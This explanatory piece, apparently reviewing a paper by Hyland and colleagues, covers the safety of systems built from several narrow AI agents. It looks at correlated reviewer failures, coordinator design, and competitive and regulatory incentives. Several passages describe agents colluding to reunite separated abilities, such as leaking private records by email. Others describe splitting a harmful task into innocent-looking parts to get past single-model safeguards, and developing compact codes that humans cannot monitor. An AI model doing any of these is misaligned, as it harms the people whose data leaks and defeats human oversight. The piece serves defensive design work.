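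Having several agents check each other adds less safety if they share weaknesses. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmful actions get past both, but if both run on the same model and miss the same actions, 10% do. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that shared training data and tools can make failures coincide.

### What bounded agents can do together

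Limits on each agent do not automatically limit the group. Suppose one agent reads customers' private records and another sends email. Neither can leak the records alone, but they can together if they collude or if one passes on more than it should. Hyland and colleagues note that groups of agents may also get past safeguards designed for single models by dividing a harmful task into parts that each look innocent.

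Agents that can exchange messages freely can in principle recover nearly all the performance they lose from divided information, but the same messages can reunite the abilities that the designer separated. Hyland and colleagues argue that designers should therefore confine communication to channels that people can read and monitor. However, very tight limits on message length lowered success in TeamGym, and they might even make monitoring harder if agents respond by developing compact codes that people cannot read. Hyland and colleagues list preventing such codes as an open problem.

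### How much a coordinator has to know

Someone or something has to assign the work and combine the results. If that takes a highly capable agent with access to all the information and tools, the system has recreated the broad agent it was meant to avoid. Hyland and colleagues suggest restricting coordinators to routing tasks, having several independent coordinators check one another, publishing the rules for assigning work, and referring safety-critical decisions to people.

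A coordinator can work with very little information when the agents only share a resource. The one that set the price of computing capacity saw only the agents' total demand, not what they used the capacity for, yet the agents reached the best plan. A limited coordinator can be a serious handicap when the agents' work has to fit together in detail. In a small trial, the orchestrator in Yang and Shi's customer-service teams gave much more usable orders when it could see the tool definitions. It still could not use the tools itself, which suggests that a coordinator may need broad access to information without needing broad power to act.

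A coordinator that knows little can still have a lot of power. For example, a coordinator that sets the price of capacity can stop all work by leaving the price too high on a quiet day. Independent checks on coordinators are therefore useful even when the coordinators never see sensitive information, although each check adds messages and delay.

### Whether competition will allow it

Even if narrow mandates are worth the lost performance, developers and their customers may not choose them. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that systems that only give answers will lose out to systems that can act. An agent saves the time and expense of having a person carry out each recommendation. It can also choose which data to gather and which experiments to run, so it may learn faster and widen its lead. The essay compares tools with agents, but much of its argument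 also applies to the choice between narrow and broad agents.

Hyland and colleagues agree that incentives have so far favoured broad systems. A company can sell one general product for many uses, and developers know that making it larger tends to improve it. But the paper argues that narrow systems will also have commercial advantages, because a small specialised model can do a simple task more cheaply than a large general one. This argument is weaker for tasks that are hard to divide, because coordinating several narrow systems can use up the savings.

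Competition is most likely to produce the wrong choice when the harm falls on people outside the firm. Suppose a limit costs a firm 100 dollars a week and prevents an average of 300 dollars of harm, 50 to the firm and 250 to others. Keeping the limit benefits society by 200 dollars a week but leaves the firm 50 dollars worse off, and a rival that drops the limit can charge less. If the law made firms pay for the harm their agents do to others, the firm would gain 200 dollars a week by keeping the limit. Regulation can also encourage narrower systems. Hyland and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest obligations on general-purpose models, which gives developers a reason to build specialised ones.
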